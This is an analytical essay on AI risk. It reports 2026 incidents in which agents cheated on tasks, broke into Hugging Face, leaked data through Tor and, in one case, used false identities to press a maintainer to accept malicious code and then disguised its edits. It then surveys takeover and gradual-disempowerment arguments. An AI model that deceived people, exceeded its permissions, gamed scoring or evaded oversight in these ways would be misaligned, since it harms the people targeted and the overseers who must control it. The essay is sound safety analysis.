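In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. An agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and left accounts and files that later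 agents found and used.

On 28 July AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. They ended every run within an hour. The institute has found no resulting harm, but it notes that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were vigilant.

AISI concludes that the agents acted to complete the task. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. The prompt can't be the whole explanation, because in other runs the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly and still did things it wasn't permitted to do. AISI does not yet know when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

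The choice of model seems to have mattered. Agents took unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%), one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%), and none of the 44 with the other five models. But the 21% is not a reliable rate, because agents that reuse earlier agents' accounts are not acting independently.

### Sorting the cases

Most of what the agents took was meant to help them complete their assigned task or pass it by cheating. The Hugging Face case partly answers the previous section's question of whether a program would still take a resource that did not help with its task. One agent, which directed hundreds of others on the message board, had some of them check whether Hugging Face's network was connected to the machines that ran the test. They found no connection, and the agent then seemed to drop the attack. METR cautions that the agent's transcript ends soon afterwards,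 so it may have run out of time. Mythos 5's search for money fits the same pattern. It was looking for money to pay for a phone number, and Anthropic's account mentions no further attempt after it had an email address.

None of these incidents is a clear case of an agent taking resources to keep itself running. Agents at OpenAI created lasting administrator accounts on the shared server and saved notes on the message board so that the notes would survive when their environments reset. But this preserved their access and their work, and many agents were willing to end their own runs. Some tried to crash the program they were supposed to attack, to see whether a doctored copy would replace it, even though failure would leave them unable to complete their task. One agent agreed to finish early, with a large budget left, so that the others could learn about the scorer. OpenAI also kept the ability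 to shut the agents down, and by 25 July it had stopped all use of the research model.

An agent trying to keep itself running beyond its developer's reach would need the skills for rogue replication. AISI tested these skills separately in RepliBench, published in April 2025. Models at the time succeeded at many of the individual tasks, such as renting cloud servers, but struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last. AISI judged that they did not pose a credible threat of self-replication. That result is now old, and Mythos 5's trouble with a phone number in 2026 is only one example of the remaining obstacles. According to Anthropic, none of its models copied itself out during the three incidents.

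Misconfiguration is enough to explain the case in which Anthropic's research model stopped by itself, and it explains much of what Mythos 5 did on PyPI. It also contributed to the other cases. AISI's prompt was sometimes faulty, and OpenAI gave its agents impossible tasks by mistake. But OpenAI's agents also had to find and exploit an unknown security flaw to leave the sandbox, so misconfiguration alone does not explain their escape.

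### Do the cases support the argument from instrumental goals?

The Hugging Face intrusion supports the modest version of the argument. Nobody asked the agents to obtain internet access, credentials or other people's computers. They had a narrow goal, and many reasoned in writing that these things would help them reach it. Task difficulty also had the effect the argument implies, since an agent has less use for extra resources when it can reach its goal by the permitted route. The 198 unsolved tasks make up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

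Another explanation is that training had rewarded the agents for probing their surroundings, and they did it out of something like habit. METR found that agents often had no clear idea of how breaking into Hugging Face would help and hoped to find something interesting. The two explanations are compatible, because training tends to reinforce whatever works, and gaining access to more resources often does, but they have different implications for other systems. If the behaviour comes mainly from flawed training exercises, developers can correct them, but that will not be enough if any sufficiently capable agent can work out for itself that resources are useful. The incident does not settle which explanation is closer to the truth.

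In some cases, the agents' readiness to sacrifice their own runs is consistent with the argument, even though survival is usually listed first among instrumental goals. Agents that had seen the calculated flag believed that the scorer would disqualify them whatever they did, and one of them wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Omohundro's chess robot would likewise have no reason to resist being switched off once it had lost its game. But agents also helped others when it brought them no benefit and put their own task at risk. The argument does not predict this, because it is about single agents, each pursuing its own goal. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate, and believes that this training carried over to the message board.

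None of this is evidence that the agents sought power over people. They often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but METR found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to avoid detection by humans. The agent that created false identities in AISI's test is more worrying in this respect, because its plan included deceiving a person.

### Anecdotes and leading prompts

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, several of them at AISI, criticises this kind of evidence in general. It compares research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, with 1970s attempts to teach sign language to apes. The ape researchers relied on striking anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee that signed "water" and "bird" when it saw a swan. Later analysis of recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, found that many of his signs followed prompts from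 his teachers. The paper argues that work on AI has similar faults. Researchers report memorable episodes without saying how often they occur or comparing them with a control condition, write prompts that push the model towards the behaviour they are looking for, and describe the results in terms of human motives.

This criticism applies only partly to the 2026 incidents. No experimenter set them up to demonstrate misbehaviour, and the agents' actions ran counter to OpenAI's instructions. In the largest case, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI had identified its own agents as the cause. That is hard to reconcile with the suspicion of some commentators, reported by Out-Law, that the developers were staging a publicity stunt. Outsiders also confirmed some of the effects, which can be established without interpreting a model's reasoning.

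However, every agent had been told to hack something, with safety filters off. Anthropic gave its models false information, and AISI did not tell its agents what they must not do on the internet. At OpenAI, the agents also prompted one another. A quarter of the 100 agents in METR's sample joined the attack at least partly because another agent had assigned them work or split it with them. The participation of 700 agents is therefore closer to one large event than to 700 separate decisions.

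The disclosures are better evidence of frequency than anecdotes are, because they include the runs in which nothing happened. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 are about one in 23,500, compared with one in 12 for AISI. These rates are so far apart that neither can be taken as the rate at which AI agents misbehave. AISI's agents all had open internet access and a hard task, while Anthropic's search covered many kinds of tests.

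The criticism applies most strongly to claims about motive. METR describes agents as excited or altruistic based on what they wrote, but what a model writes may not be what caused its behaviour. Anthropic notes that its three incidents were not a controlled comparison, so they cannot show that newer models behave better.

After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked infrastructure outside the scope of ExploitGym, first with the sparse instructions the company uses in research and then with the instructions and software that surround its public products. In preliminary results, the product set-up reduced these attacks by a factor of more than 100. The behaviour therefore depends heavily on the conditions around the model. This offers some reassurance about ordinary use, but less about research and testing, where developers run their newest models without those protections.

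## Takeover by AI systems

In an AI takeover, people would lose the ability to switch AI systems off, and governments, companies and armies could not regain it even by working together. The agents that broke into Hugging Face took computers and credentials nobody had given them, but OpenAI could still switch them off. An agent could move towards a takeover by copying itself onto rented servers or emptying a bank account, but neither act is a takeover while police, courts and network engineers can still respond effectively.

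An AI takeover is, by definition, against humanity's will, so the term doesn't cover people knowingly choosing to share power with AI systems. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, allows that this may eventually be the right path for humanity. If a dictator uses obedient AI to seize a country, that is misuse rather than an AI takeover. A takeover also need not kill anyone, so the claim that it would cause human extinction needs its own argument.

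### One system outgrows all opposition

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a takeover in four stages. First, researchers build an AI that can help improve AI. Second, this sets off the explosion of improvement that Good predicted, and the system comes to far surpass people at planning, hacking, persuasion and inventing technology. Third, it prepares in secret while behaving cooperatively, because people could still switch it off if it resisted openly. Fourth, it acts openly once it has what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world.

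Most of the scenario depends on how long the second stage takes. If the improvement takes decades, competitors can catch up and governments have time to react, but if it takes days, a single project could end up far ahead of everyone else.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligent system built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, whoever built it. Their reasoning is that developers train AI systems rather than designing them part by part, so they cannot choose what the systems end up pursuing. The book includes a story of how this might happen, but Yudkowsky and Soares offer its details only as an illustration. They compare their prediction to expecting a novice to lose to a chess champion without knowing which moves will be played.

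A critic can dispute the comparison with chess. Chess players have opposed aims by definition, but a new AI system might not oppose people at all. Players also start with equal pieces, whereas a new AI system that did oppose people would begin with very few resources.

Soares had already addressed the problem of resources in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He thinks the quality of a system's thinking limits its ability to gain a decisive advantage. A system that could design a powerful technology could also get it made, because with an internet connection it could obtain money anonymously and hire people for physical tasks. His example is microscopic machines that spread unnoticed into every human body and then kill everyone at once. He also expects abilities to arrive in jumps, because doing 90% of the reasoning for such a machine does not produce one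 that is 90% as effective.

Carlsmith, whose replies appear alongside the comments, doubts that last point because the first aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet, and engineers needed years to build ones that could cross the Atlantic. He is more convinced by another of Soares's examples, that 100,000 hours of work by trained software engineers can achieve things that a million hours of work by six-year-olds cannot. The disagreement matters because a gradual rise in ability would give other people time to notice and build defences.

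### Many systems fail together

The second part of Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a takeover that involves many AI systems and no master plan. Christiano thinks failure probably won't look like a sudden coup by one malicious system.

The scenario begins with training, which tries a vast number of strategies and keeps the ones that score well. Some of these may be strategies for gaining influence. A system must perform well to be deployed and trusted, so these strategies would also score well, and the score could not distinguish them from strategies for simply doing the job. Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking strategies. The problem is more likely because many different goals could lead a system to seek influence. But training changes a system gradually, and it might instil roughly the right aims before the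 system is sophisticated enough to benefit from pretending to have them.

Once deployed, influence-seeking systems make themselves useful by running profitable services and giving sensible advice, so people hand them more work. Occasionally one fails badly, as when an automated company takes the money and disappears. Developers respond by screening for good behaviour, but unless they are very careful, this rewards systems for seeming well behaved. In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano adds that AI systems will have seen far more data about their fields than any person. People now need to understand a field quite well to deploy AI in it, but AI may take over that work too.

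In Christiano's scenario, society comes to depend so heavily on automated systems that it could not recover if many of them failed at once. Good behaviour then stops being the best way for these systems to keep their influence. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack causes the first failures. These failures create conditions that other systems never encountered in training, so more of them fail, and frightened people make further mistakes. Afterwards, many capable influence-seeking systems remain, and people probably can't get rid of them. Christiano also describes a version without visible destruction, in which military leaders give an order and discover that their automated forces ignore it.

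The Hugging Face intrusion is some evidence that AI failures can be linked, because most of the agents were copies of one model and built on one another's discoveries. It is much weaker evidence for the first step, since nothing indicates that those agents were hiding a long-term aim.

Christiano's version also suggests a different defence from Bostrom's. Societies could keep the ability to run essential services without AI, so that they never reach the point where they cannot recover. He warns that this might be very expensive.

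### Automated research inside a racing company

Christiano expects that if AI progresses fast enough, much the same problem will arise inside a single AI lab before the systems have spread through the economy. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues, describes such a scenario month by month.

A fictional American company called OpenBrain trains AI agents mainly to do AI research. China steals one of its models early in 2027, and after that neither the American nor the Chinese government wants to slow down. By September, hundreds of thousands of copies of a model called Agent-4 are doing the company's research faster than its staff can follow. Agent-4 cares about making research progress and treats the company's safety rules as obstacles. When the company asks it to design its successor, it plans to make the successor loyal to itself. Staff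 find evidence of this but no proof, and a small committee has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while a Chinese competitor is only months behind.

The story has two endings. In one, the committee keeps using Agent-4. Agent-4's successor gains the trust of the government and the army, reaches a sham peace agreement with its Chinese counterpart, and kills humanity with biological weapons once robots can run the economy. In the other, the committee restricts Agent-4 and returns to models whose reasoning people can read. Humans stay in control, but a very small group holds most of the power.

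The company gives Agent-4 computers, a research role and the job of training the next model, so it never has to escape or find money for servers. Defences against rogue replication, such as identity checks by hosting firms, would therefore do little to stop it.

In early 2026 the authors graded their predictions for 2025 and found that, on the measures they could quantify, AI had progressed at roughly 65% of the pace in the story. If that ratio held, the events of September 2027, set 29 months after publication, would take about 45 months and arrive in January 2029. This simple scaling does not account for the story's expectation that progress will accelerate once AI does the research. The grading also covers the least controversial part of the scenario, and getting the pace of 2025 partly right is no evidence that a system like Agent-4 would work against its developer.

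### Carlsmith's six premises

The general warning in a detailed story can be right even if most of the details are wrong. Carlsmith, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, therefore set out the steps that such a catastrophe would typically involve and gave each one a probability.

Joe Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy, hacking or persuasion. They make plans and carry them out. They also understand reasonably well what they could achieve by gaining power over people. He calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

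| Premise, by 2070 | Probability if the earlier premises hold | Probability that all premises so far hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but look attractive enough to deploy | 40% | 21% |
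| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power this way, and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5%. He would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises, such as one caused by a system built out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. In a May 2022 note, he raised his overall estimate to more than 10% but gave no new figures for the individual premises.

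Under the third premise, a developer only needs a system that won't seek power in the circumstances it will actually meet, though Carlsmith thinks it would be very difficult to build one that would never seek power under any circumstances. The developer can make the task easier by limiting what the system can do. Carlsmith also thinks that training strongly against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and that ordinary testing would reveal many faults. He doesn't put the premise's probability below 40% because a system might deceive its testers, and because competition might lead some companies to deploy systems they know to be risky.

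The fourth premise requires $1 trillion in damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina (about $160 billion). Carlsmith expects a good number of smaller failures before then, so the premise would come true only if people had seen warnings and not responded adequately.

He calls all these numbers unstable. When he entered low and high estimates for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also notes that he mostly discusses the subject with friends and colleagues, who are heavily selected for being worried about it.

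### Changing one premise

Halving any one of the six probabilities halves the result. Raising them has unequal effects, because some are already high. If the sixth premise were certain, the result would rise only from 5.1% to 5.4%. If either the third or the fifth were certain, it would rise to 12.8%. Someone who thinks trillion-dollar damage would lead to permanent disempowerment only 5% of the time, but accepts the other five estimates, gets 0.6%.

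The estimate can also rise without anyone becoming more pessimistic about alignment. If people come to treat the first two premises as certain because companies are visibly building such systems, multiplying Carlsmith's other four figures gives 9.9%.

Soares worked with a shorter version of the argument that Carlsmith had included as a check.

| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
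| APS systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 85% |
| Systems that would seek power are much easier to build, and still attractive to deploy | 35% | 95% |
| Deployed systems disempower humanity catastrophically | 20% | 95% |
| All three | about 5% | 77% |

Their totals differ by a factor of about 17. The first row, on timing, contributes a factor of 1.3, the second 2.7, and the last almost 5, so they disagree most about whether misaligned systems, once deployed, would win. Soares expects a single system to gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world, whereas Carlsmith thinks it quite possible that people would contain and correct even serious failures.

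Thorstad disputes the inference from the third premise to the fourth. He points out that "misaligned" can describe very small faults, such as a system caring slightly too much about people drinking green tea, which would not make it dangerous. For the argument to work, a system has to place far too little value on people keeping control, or value something else so much that it outweighs the loss of that control. Thorstad finds that no known example of a system learning the wrong goal comes close to this. Carlsmith adds up the damage from many systems, so no single one has to be that extreme. But those systems would still have to keep taking power when the harm to people was already enormous, and evidence of small faults does not establish that they would.

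### The objection to multiplying premises

Soares suspects that even his own 77% is too low, partly because of what Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. The claim is that, for three reasons, dividing an argument into many steps makes the overall probability come out too low.

People hesitate to call anything nearly certain. If a forecaster never gives a premise more than a 90% probability, multiplying the probabilities of six premises gives at most 53%, and twelve premises at most 28%, even if the conclusion is practically certain.

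They also find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have really come true. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careful or careless with AI. In a careful world the fourth premise has a 40% chance of being true and the fifth a 10% chance, while in a careless world the chances are 90% and 70%. The averages are 65% and 40%, the same as Carlsmith's figures, and their product is 26%. But the actual chance that both are true is

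½ × 0.4 × 0.1 + ½ × 0.9 × 0.7 = 33.5%.

The product is too low because trillion-dollar damage would be a sign that the world is careless. Taking this into account raises the probability of the fifth premise to about 52%.

Finally, a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises is false, so the product of their probabilities leaves out some scenarios. Carlsmith accepts this and treats his estimate as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI.

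He still defends dividing arguments into steps, because a single overall guess can hide how many things have to go wrong. To check for bias, he rewrote the argument with three premises, and again as a series of ways humanity might escape. The results agreed with his first estimate, but he admits the check is weak because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises. The objection gives a good reason to distrust the precision of the 5%, and some reason to think it too low. It doesn't justify any particular higher figure, and Soares's 77% comes mostly from his different views about AI.

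### How a takeover could physically succeed

An AI system without a body would need people or machines to act for it. Carlsmith suggests it could pay, persuade or threaten people, or make them promises. It could influence elections, lobby against monitoring, or support a political party or dictator that suited its purposes. It could also rely heavily on peaceful means, selling goods and services that people want. Copies of one system might coordinate much better than any human organisation, and Carlsmith thinks even systems with different aims might cooperate against people.

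In an open conflict between people and AI systems, each side would have advantages. Biological weapons do not harm software, and a system with copies in many places offers no obvious target for retaliation, which weakens deterrence. But people built the world's infrastructure for their own use. An AI system would also need time to develop new weapons, however fast it processes information, because some kinds of research need laboratories, workers and physical experiments.

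Carlsmith told Soares that most of the takeover stories he finds convincing depend on nanotechnology or biotechnology, especially combined with almost unlimited hacking ability. He finds it harder to explain how a system without these could take over through persuasion, business or conventional weapons. Soares answered that hacking, new technology and physical effects nobody has discovered yet would easily be enough. The appeal to undiscovered physics adds little to the argument because critics cannot rule it out.

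### Could AI kill everyone?

In 2025 RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, published a study of whether AI could cause human extinction if it tried. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it using three known dangers.

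Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, the team expects that some people would survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter. There are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs.

The team considers disease a plausible route to extinction. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer writes that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A disease would have to kill more than 99.9999% of the world's eight billion people to leave fewer than 5,000 survivors. The team thinks somebody could probably design a combination of pathogens with nearly 100% lethality, but the AI would still have to reach the communities that isolated themselves.

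The third route is geoengineering, meaning deliberate large-scale change to the climate. Some greenhouse gases are much stronger than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. The team calculates that a few hundred million tonnes of them, which is less than the mass of plastic people produce in a year, could make the whole planet uninhabitable. Carbon dioxide would not be enough, because people could move towards the poles, so an AI would have to arrange production of the stronger gases while evading international monitoring.

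Vermeer's team concludes that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the aim of doing so, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to hide its actions and persuade people to help it, and the ability to keep operating after society collapsed. The team thinks someone could plausibly create such an AI, perhaps unintentionally, but none of the team's scenarios could happen by accident.

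These findings weaken the idea that a war or epidemic started by AI would automatically wipe out humanity. They are less reassuring about what might follow a takeover. The Existential Risk Observatory, which works on such dangers, replied to RAND that killing a population is easy for whoever already controls it, as many genocides have shown. An AI in control would not have to hurry, because its control would probably last. Having to persuade people to hide its actions is an obstacle only for an AI that people could still defeat. The reply is therefore sound for an AI already in control, but it assumes the takeover and would need to explain how one could happen.

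How much RAND's result lowers the overall risk depends on which outcomes one counts. In October 2026 Sienicki and Sienicki separated the relevant probabilities in their failure-mode analysis, which traces how a failure could spread and which barriers might stop it:

P(permanent endpoint by way of a catastrophe) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − *Q*).

Here *Q* is the chance that, after a catastrophe, humanity avoids extinction, irrecoverable collapse and permanent disempowerment. If a catastrophe had a 10% chance and *Q* were 95%, this route would contribute 0.5%. These numbers are only an illustration, because Sienicki and Sienicki give no estimates of their own. RAND's work is about extinction. Many people might survive an attack but never regain control, so *Q* can be much lower than the chance of biological survival.

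The formula also leaves out endpoints that people reach without a catastrophe, which Sienicki and Sienicki add separately. One would be Christiano's scenario in which military forces quietly stop obeying their leaders. Another would be a takeover by an AI that kept everyone alive, which no fact about warheads or pathogens makes less likely.

### Is intelligence enough?

Critics object that intelligence is different from power. Carlsmith partly agrees, pointing out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. Humans owe much of their power to culture, tools and cooperation, and a person with none of these might do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Sienicki and Sienicki add that a system can excel at mathematics or science but have little influence if people limit what it can access.

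The usual reply is that an AI would not have to build a civilisation from nothing, because it could use existing technology, hire people and create its own organisations. The 2026 incidents only partly support this reply. Skill at hacking gave agents access to other people's computers much more readily than it gave them money. Mythos 5, for example, could not even pay for a phone number. Neither computer access nor money amounts to power over a government.

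### Would rival systems resist?

If many companies have powerful AI, a system that tried to take over would face others of similar ability. This is a strong objection to Bostrom's version but a weaker one to Christiano's, where the defending systems come from the same kind of training and may also seek influence. Christiano compares efforts to suppress influence-seeking to an immune system, and they work only while the defenders understand more than the systems they are trying to suppress. Once people can't keep up, they have to automate the defence and need to know whether they can trust it. METR faced a small version of this problem when it used GPT-5.6 Sol to investigate an attack that the model had joined.

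Rivalry between AI systems protects people only if some of the strongest systems reliably work for them. Carlsmith worries that safer methods may make a system more expensive or less capable, which would put careful developers at a disadvantage. He can imagine compromises in which people share power with misaligned systems they cannot remove. He doubts these would be stable, because systems with long-term aims would still have reasons to seek more power.

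### Would warnings come first?

Carlsmith accounts for this objection in his estimates. He thinks people might contain a series of increasingly severe failures, such as AI systems stealing money or seizing infrastructure, and respond to each with recalls, new laws or international agreements. There are precedents for such restraint. Nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to use less nuclear power, and societies have largely avoided human cloning for ethical reasons.

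Christiano also gives reasons why it might not be enough. AI might improve so quickly that there is little time between the first serious failure and one that people can't recover from. Companies might keep deploying risky systems because their competitors do. A system with long-term aims might behave well for years after its release, until it had a good chance of taking control. He adds that if people are good at stopping small failures early, they may never see a medium-sized one that would persuade them to pay for a lasting solution.

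In the Hugging Face case, there were warnings beforehand, but OpenAI missed them or failed to act on them. Those agents made little effort to hide from people, so the case doesn't show how much warning there would be if a system did hide.

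## Gradual loss of human influence

In gradual disempowerment, people hand power to AI themselves, usually for sensible reasons, rather than losing it in a takeover. A company lets AI choose its suppliers because AI chooses better, a ministry lets AI draft its regulations, and people spend their evenings talking to AI companions. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that enough decisions like these could leave humanity permanently unable to direct its own future, even if every AI system does what its owner asks.

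Ordinary automation also replaces human work, but people keep the power to reverse it. A city that automates its trains can hire drivers again if passengers complain, because it still has voters, a budget and people who know how to drive trains. Losing a skill does not always mean losing influence, either. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS.

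### Getting what is easy to measure

The first part of Christiano's *What failure looks like* is about the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. Influence-seeking systems appear only in the second part. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages, see which ones work and send more of those. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants is harder, because there is no quick way to measure whether the help succeeded. Similarly, it is easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime, and easier to raise people's reported satisfaction than to help them live well. Christiano expects machine learning to widen this gap in difficulty, because training keeps whatever scores best.

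Suppose a city tells an AI system to reduce reported burglaries. The system finds that better street lighting lowers the number slightly, but a longer reporting form lowers it much more because fewer victims report. Officials notice, restore the old form and start judging the system by a yearly survey of victims. The system then learns which reassuring messages, sent a week before the survey, make people forget small thefts. Christiano expects fixes like the officials' to work for a while, but he expects the systems to eventually become too complicated for people to correct. Other systems that also pursue a score would then take over the job of correcting them, and human reasoning about the future would have little effect on where society goes.

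In the comments on the essay, Carl Shulman objected that this halfway state would be unstable. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and undo most of the manipulation, while people who could no longer do that would lose nearly everything. Christiano accepted that the period might be brief and that a takeover might follow within about a year. He also said he expected people to solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. On his account, people may not have decades to respond even if they lose control gradually.

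### Companies that stop needing customers

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch described how a whole economy might gradually stop serving human needs. His story begins with software that recommends more profitable decisions to managers. The software turns out to be able to do most of the managers' work, and companies that refuse to use it fall behind. Highly automated companies in construction, materials, utilities and manufacturing then trade more and more with one another, forming what Critch calls a production web, which can run without any outside company. These companies replace nearly all their staff, who receive generous retirement packages.

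For a time people benefit from very cheap goods. This makes the companies hard to challenge in court, because competition cases depend on showing harm to consumers. Regulators cannot follow the transactions. By the time people agree that the companies are not serving their interests, they depend on the companies too heavily to stop them. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines don't need, until humans die out.

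Critch tells the story in three versions. In one, managers lose their jobs first; in another, engineers do; and in the third, banks automate themselves instead of being bypassed. All three end the same way because competition rewards whoever automates next. If this is right, making one company's AI safe would not be enough, since a less careful company could take its place. Critch therefore wants to reduce the competitive pressure.

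The last step of the story is the weakest. Companies have owners who need to eat, and if feeding humanity took 1% of a vastly larger economy's output, a company that paid its share would grow only slightly more slowly than one that didn't. Critch writes that the companies' true objectives are opaque and come from training that rewarded productive business practices, so part of the problem is ordinary misalignment. The rest depends on the story's assumption that competition is so severe that even a small cost would drive a company out of business. Kulveit and colleagues quote Critch's own 2024 estimate of a 50% chance, on top of other dangers from AI, that humanity will gradually cede control in a way that leads to extinction.

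### What institutions needed people for

*Gradual Disempowerment* begins with two reasons why economies, governments and cultures serve human interests fairly well. The first is that people deliberately steer them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The second is that these institutions could not function without people, so they had to keep them alive, reasonably healthy and willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state that could run without people.

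In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century. Wages let people buy things, and companies decide what to produce based on what people buy. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to more complex ones. AI may be able to do the complex ones too. Companies can copy it cheaply, and they don't have to pay it a minimum wage or make social security contributions for it. People also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which leaves employers with fewer humans to hire.

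Rising wages would not rule out a gradual loss of human influence. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from the economists Korinek and Suh, wages grow at first and then collapse before AI can do every task. After that, the milder possibility is relative disempowerment, in which people may be richer than today, through investments or state payments, but have less and less influence over the economy. The more severe possibility is absolute disempowerment, in which AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people can't afford necessities.

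Governments have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. The need for skilled workers and motivated armies gave rulers a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator has to worry about police who refuse orders or sympathise with protesters. Automated forces would remove that worry, and AI surveillance might let a government stop a protest before it began. Elections could continue, but ministers might rely on AI to decide which laws to pass, draft them and interpret existing law.

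Culture, in the broad sense of beliefs, customs and art, has depended on people to carry it. Harmful ideologies have often spread, but those that ruined their followers tended to disappear with them, which limited the damage. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this limit could vanish once AI systems create and pass on ideas themselves. Their early example is "Sydney", an erratic and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and a few lines of prompting could later bring out similar behaviour in another company's model. The harm was small, and people did much of the spreading, so the example illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show that it is powerful.

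### How the damage spreads

A healthy institution can restrain a failing one, as when governments regulate companies, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that harm can spread through the same connections. For decades, the tobacco industry used its profits to influence governments and public opinion. Companies that profit from replacing workers with AI would have similar reasons to lobby for laws that permit it and to promote a culture that welcomes it. If they succeeded, they would earn more and could spend more on lobbying.

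Remedies in one area can also reduce people's influence in another. If the state supports people who have lost their wages, they keep an income but become dependent on the state at a time when it needs them less. If the state protects people from manipulative AI media, it gains power over what they read and hear.

*Memetic Capture* (2026) claims that the spiral begins with culture, because people's values shape their politics and their politics shape economic rules. As evidence, it states that recommendation algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections, but the work it cites for this dates from 2014, before most of the elections people have in mind. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, each institution faces its own pressure to adopt AI, so the decline could start in any of them. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) adds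 that governments might fail to respond because visible emergencies keep distracting them from slow losses.

### A state that lives on AI taxes

The following figures are invented, but they show how a change in revenue could alter a government's incentives.

| Yearly revenue, $ billion | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes on wages and workers' spending | 80 | 20 |
| Taxes on AI companies | 0 | 160 |
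| Other | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 200 |

Suppose the government could save $10 billion a year by cutting schools, but the cut would eventually reduce the taxes workers pay by a quarter. If workers paid $80 billion a year in taxes before AI, the cut would cost the government $20 billion a year in lost revenue, so even a finance minister who cared only about the budget would oppose it. If AI then reduced workers' taxes to $20 billion a year, the cut would cost only $5 billion, and the same minister would support it.

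Strikes also lose force. A strike that halved workers' taxes for a year would once have cut the government's budget by 40%, but would now cut it by 5%, as long as the AI companies kept operating. The government has twice as much money as before and could afford far better schools, but it no longer loses much by neglecting them.

Political scientists call a country that lives on income such as oil revenue a rentier state. Kulveit and colleagues use such states as their existing example of governments that depend little on their citizens. People who pay little tax take less part in politics, and the government can use the oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, draws the same comparison but claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments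 have spent heavily on their citizens. These two countries fit relative disempowerment much better, because many people there live comfortably but cannot vote their ruler out.

The comparison leaves out, among other things, how much depends on the institutions a state has before the money arrives. Norway was already a democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969, and it has remained one. This favours acting early, as *Position* also recommends, while governments still need their workers.

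Oil states also still need people to staff their armies, police forces and ministries. A state with capable AI might not, so in this respect the comparison may understate the danger. AI companies, unlike oil fields, can also lobby and move abroad, so a government that no longer depended on its citizens might still depend on its largest taxpayers. If a single company paid a quarter of the AI taxes in the table, it would contribute $40 billion, twice as much as all the workers, and could threaten to leave.

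### Voters and owners

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, argues that the protection against most kinds of disempowerment will be political, because humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues accept that these rights could remain in law, but doubt they would give people much influence if governments no longer needed citizens and if nobody could understand what the AI systems carrying out the law were doing. A country that restricted AI might also fall behind less cautious ones.

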